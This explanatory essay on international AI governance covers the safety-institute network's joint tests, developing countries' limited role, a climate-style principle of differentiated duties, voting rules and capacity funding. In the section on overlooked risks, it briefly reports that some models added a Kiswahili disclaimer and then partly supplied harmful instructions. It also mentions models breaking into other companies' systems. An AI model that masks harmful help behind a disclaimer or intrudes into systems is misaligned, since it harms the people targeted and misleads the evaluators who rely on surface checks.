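In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same model the same public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. They recorded every choice that might affect the score, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, and then compared their findings. This addresses a serious problem, because two careful laboratories can get different scores from the same model without knowing why.

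A larger test in early 2025 examined whether models' safeguards worked in languages other than English, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Another, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led that on cybersecurity. Two models acted as agents while two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the judgments.

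The network focused more on the method than on the scores, so its tests neither cleared nor stopped any model. Their practical result was the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to make results comparable and how to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic's early tests had failed to get the best performance from its models, so the guidance is useful even to the strongest companies.

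The record partly supports the case for small groups. The network produced three joint tests within nine months of its launch, while the UN took almost two years to go from promising a dialogue to holding its first session. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after July 2025, and no network test gave warning before models broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

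### Who did what in the joint tests

Joining a small group does not give every member equal influence. Adan and colleagues, most at Oxford or the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, categorized what each of the ten institutes did in all three tests. They separated the authority to design a test from control over the computers, models and money needed to run it. An evaluator that has only the authority to design a test depends on others to run it and cannot repeat it later.

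In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew between the two tests in 2025. In the multilingual test, Kenyan staff labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent test, they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leads did the same. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the scoring used instruments that Kenya had not designed. Four institutes contributed substantially to the agent test's design without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not run models.

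Kenya, the network's poorest member, has no documented model runs, but neither does Canada. Canadian staff translated, labelled and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, much as the Kenyans did for Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues conclude that how the work is arranged matters as well as national income, though they concede that the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger part. Small states can also lead. Singapore, with about six million people, ran the multilingual tests on its own platform.

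The division of work may have affected quality. In the test on agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had no control over the judges. A shortage of training data could explain the result just as well, because models do worse in most languages with little digital text. Still, the people most likely to notice when a judge misread a Kiswahili conversation had little power to correct the error.

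### What the missing countries lack

Cai and Guan give the fullest account of the gaps in infrastructure and skills. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the 4,438 they count in the United States. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. Governments also lack the auditors, procurement lawyers and engineers they need to carry out a national AI strategy.

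Some of these figures are less informative than they seem, because a count of data centres ignores their size. By the same count, Germany and Britain each have about 500 data centres and China has 369, yet China has 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second to the United States with 75%. The report also comes from a Chinese university and appeared at the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO. It describes China's initiatives more favourably than American ones, though it warns that relying on Chinese infrastructure can create dependence too.

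Open models only partly close the gap. A ministry can download one for free and adapt it to a local language, but it needs chips and engineers to run it and usually cannot see the training data. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel warned that many developing countries rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

#### Risks that get less attention

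Excluding these countries also means losing some of what they know. The Kenyan institute added scams that its staff thought important. In the multilingual test, some models attached a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An evaluation that checked only for the disclaimer would have passed them. The UN panel noted that translation errors in some languages can affect diagnoses and treatment.

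Other harms occur before anyone uses a model. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, point to the harms of mining, data processing and natural resource use, which fall on workers and communities far from the people who benefit. Companies can also exploit differences between countries, since the same system may face close scrutiny in one and almost none in another. A safety test of the finished model would not detect these harms or the differences in scrutiny.

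Wider membership would change the agenda as well as the votes. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably fear that a universal body would spend its time on issues such as broadband. But governments also need capacity for safety, because without it they cannot inspect the systems their hospitals use. The two goals still compete for money and diplomats' time, so it seems better to have a capable group test the most dangerous models than to make 193 governments rank everything on one list. The other governments would then need some way to add risks to that group's work and see its results.

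### The climate rule applied to AI

Climate negotiators also faced a danger shared by unequal countries. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has to help protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead, both because they caused most of the past emissions and because they have more money and technology. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the rule as an example of tying a country's legal duties to what it is able to do.

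Climate treaties have applied the rule in different ways. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for about three dozen industrial countries and none for China, India or other developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country submits a plan and reports on it, but chooses its own target. Rich countries also have to help pay for climate action in poorer ones.

Several groups want a similar rule for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, proposes differentiated duties modelled on the climate rule. The *Joint statement* (2026) by two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asks the Geneva meeting to adopt the principle. According to Third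 World Network, the coalitions argue that an unequal world economy undermines infrastructure and skills in developing countries, so richer countries owe them support to build both.

For AI, a claim to assistance is worth far more than lighter duties. A country with no advanced AI developer has no model to test or secure, so an exemption from testing saves it nothing. Help with computing, training and access would let it do things it cannot do now.

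The climate categories would also work badly for AI. The 1992 convention lists China as a developing country, but China is the second most powerful country in AI. Cai and Guan put India, Kenya and the Pacific islands in three different groups because their capabilities and priorities differ so much. A fixed list of rich and poor countries would already be out of date when governments signed it. A measure such as the computing power within a country's borders would adjust automatically, though a government could evade it by letting its companies build computing capacity abroad.

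### Would an exemption cost poorer countries their say?

Persson and Hedlund warned that people with no responsibility for AI's direction may also lose their say in it. The climate treaties are a partial counterexample. Countries without Kyoto targets remained full parties and took part in the yearly conferences on equal terms. Developing countries hold 12 of the 24 seats on the Green Climate Fund's board, although rich countries supply most of its money.

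Developing countries had leverage in climate negotiations that most of them would lack in AI. Their emissions were growing, so no climate agreement could succeed for long without them. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and could make a workable agreement on advanced models without consulting any African country. Exempting developing countries from binding emissions limits also met political opposition in the United States. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

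How much say an exempt country keeps depends heavily on the voting rule. In the following illustration, an AI agency charges each UN member in proportion to its share of computing power.

| How votes are allocated | United States | China | Other 191 countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to payments | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| One country, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Half by each method | 38% | 8% | 54% |

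If votes are proportional to payments, exempting poor countries from paying gives the biggest payer control of the agency. But the United States has little reason to join if each country has one vote. One possible compromise is to weight the two methods equally. The Global Environment Facility, which funds climate projects, uses another. When its members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from donors who provide 60% of the contributions. Under that rule, the United States could block any proposal in this example but would need 115 other countries to pass one.

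Some duties give a country information, so exempting it from them would be harmful even under a fair voting rule. The EU's AI Office receives reports on advanced models because its job is to supervise them. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and the study of twenty middle powers found no rule there on general-purpose models. Companies therefore have no South African supervisor to report to, and an exemption from supervising would make this lack of information permanent. It would be better to spare poorer countries the cost, for instance by having a regional office supervise for several of them, and to give each country the right to see the incident reports and test results that concern it.

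### Money pledged and results so far

Governments have been quicker to call for help with building AI capacity than to fund it. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors according to *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The UN secretary-general has since reported on voluntary ways to finance this work, yet in July 2026 Cai and Guan were still recommending that governments create a multilateral fund. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* proposes a global hub for AI skills and technology transfer, modelled on the UN's climate technology centre, but the hub is also only a proposal.

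China pledged 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the 130 or so developing countries in the UN's Group of 77. Eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry, but training will not give it computers or access to models.

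The US-led equivalent, a partnership called Pax Silica, has more money and a narrower purpose, which is to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. Tanner and colleagues report that its fund expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The first project will speed up shipments through Panama's ports. This may help Panama, but it doesn't give any poorer country the ability to test AI models.

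Testing AI models can be inexpensive. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of time on advanced chips for one of its studies, which at $3 an hour would cost $60. A grant paid for it, and Sunbird kept control over the design, data and publication. Another project, IrokoBench, relied on free computing credits from five sources, each with its own application and end date. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities had secured computing beyond its current work, so they could not count on testing the next release.

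Adan and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year funding, direct access to models, and having each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it. These measures are probably the best value among the remedies, because paying and keeping staff costs more than computing time at this scale. They would not be enough for testing the largest models, which also requires the developer's permission.

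Seats on international AI bodies have been the easiest form of inclusion to provide. The UN panel draws on all five UN regions, and the AI for Good Global Commission, which a UN agency launched in July, includes the presidents of Rwanda and Namibia as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. At the launch of WAICO, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cai and Guan argue, in effect, that seats are easy to provide, and that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power. They are right that these abilities are scarce. But Canada's part in the joint tests suggests that resources do not bring influence either, unless the arrangement gives a country something to run.

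Middle-sized countries have had some success by working together. Singapore's leadership of the joint tests is the best example, and the Southeast Asian countries have written common guidance on AI that each government can adapt. Kazakhstan instead joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, so it can seek chips from one side and training from the other. Cai and Guan doubt that the global South will become a unified third force, because its stronger members want industries and influence while the weaker ones want electricity and finance. They expect looser alliances on particular problems, such as the price of computing or data in local languages.

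### How international AI bodies fare on the four questions

The safety-institute network treated having a testing office as evidence of capability. This is a better test than wealth, but it does not measure how good the office is. The UN panel judged individual scientists. The Global Dialogue and WAICO required only UN membership or a signature, with no test of capability.

The panel must report and the institutes choose to test, but none of the four bodies can make decisions for national governments or developers. Tanner and colleagues record a suggestion that the UN should coordinate the existing groups, like an orchestra's conductor. That may be realistic, although the groups can leave whenever they disagree with how they are being coordinated.

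The small network has done the most for safety so far, through methods that other evaluators can use. The UN bodies have produced a shared account of the evidence and a record of what governments want. WAICO is too new to judge. Tanner and colleagues report that unnamed participants in a discussion dismissed it as mostly optics, with few African members. They seem to be wrong about the African membership, since Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), an Arabic news report, counts ten African states among the 29 founders, a larger share than Africa has in the UN.

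Singapore and Britain gained influence over how evaluators work, and China gained an organisation on its territory. Poorer countries gained places in discussions, and Kenya also helped choose what to test. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing modestly restrains both, because each wants other countries to join its side. It does less for safety, because the two governments that could do the most about the strongest models share membership only in the bodies with the least power.
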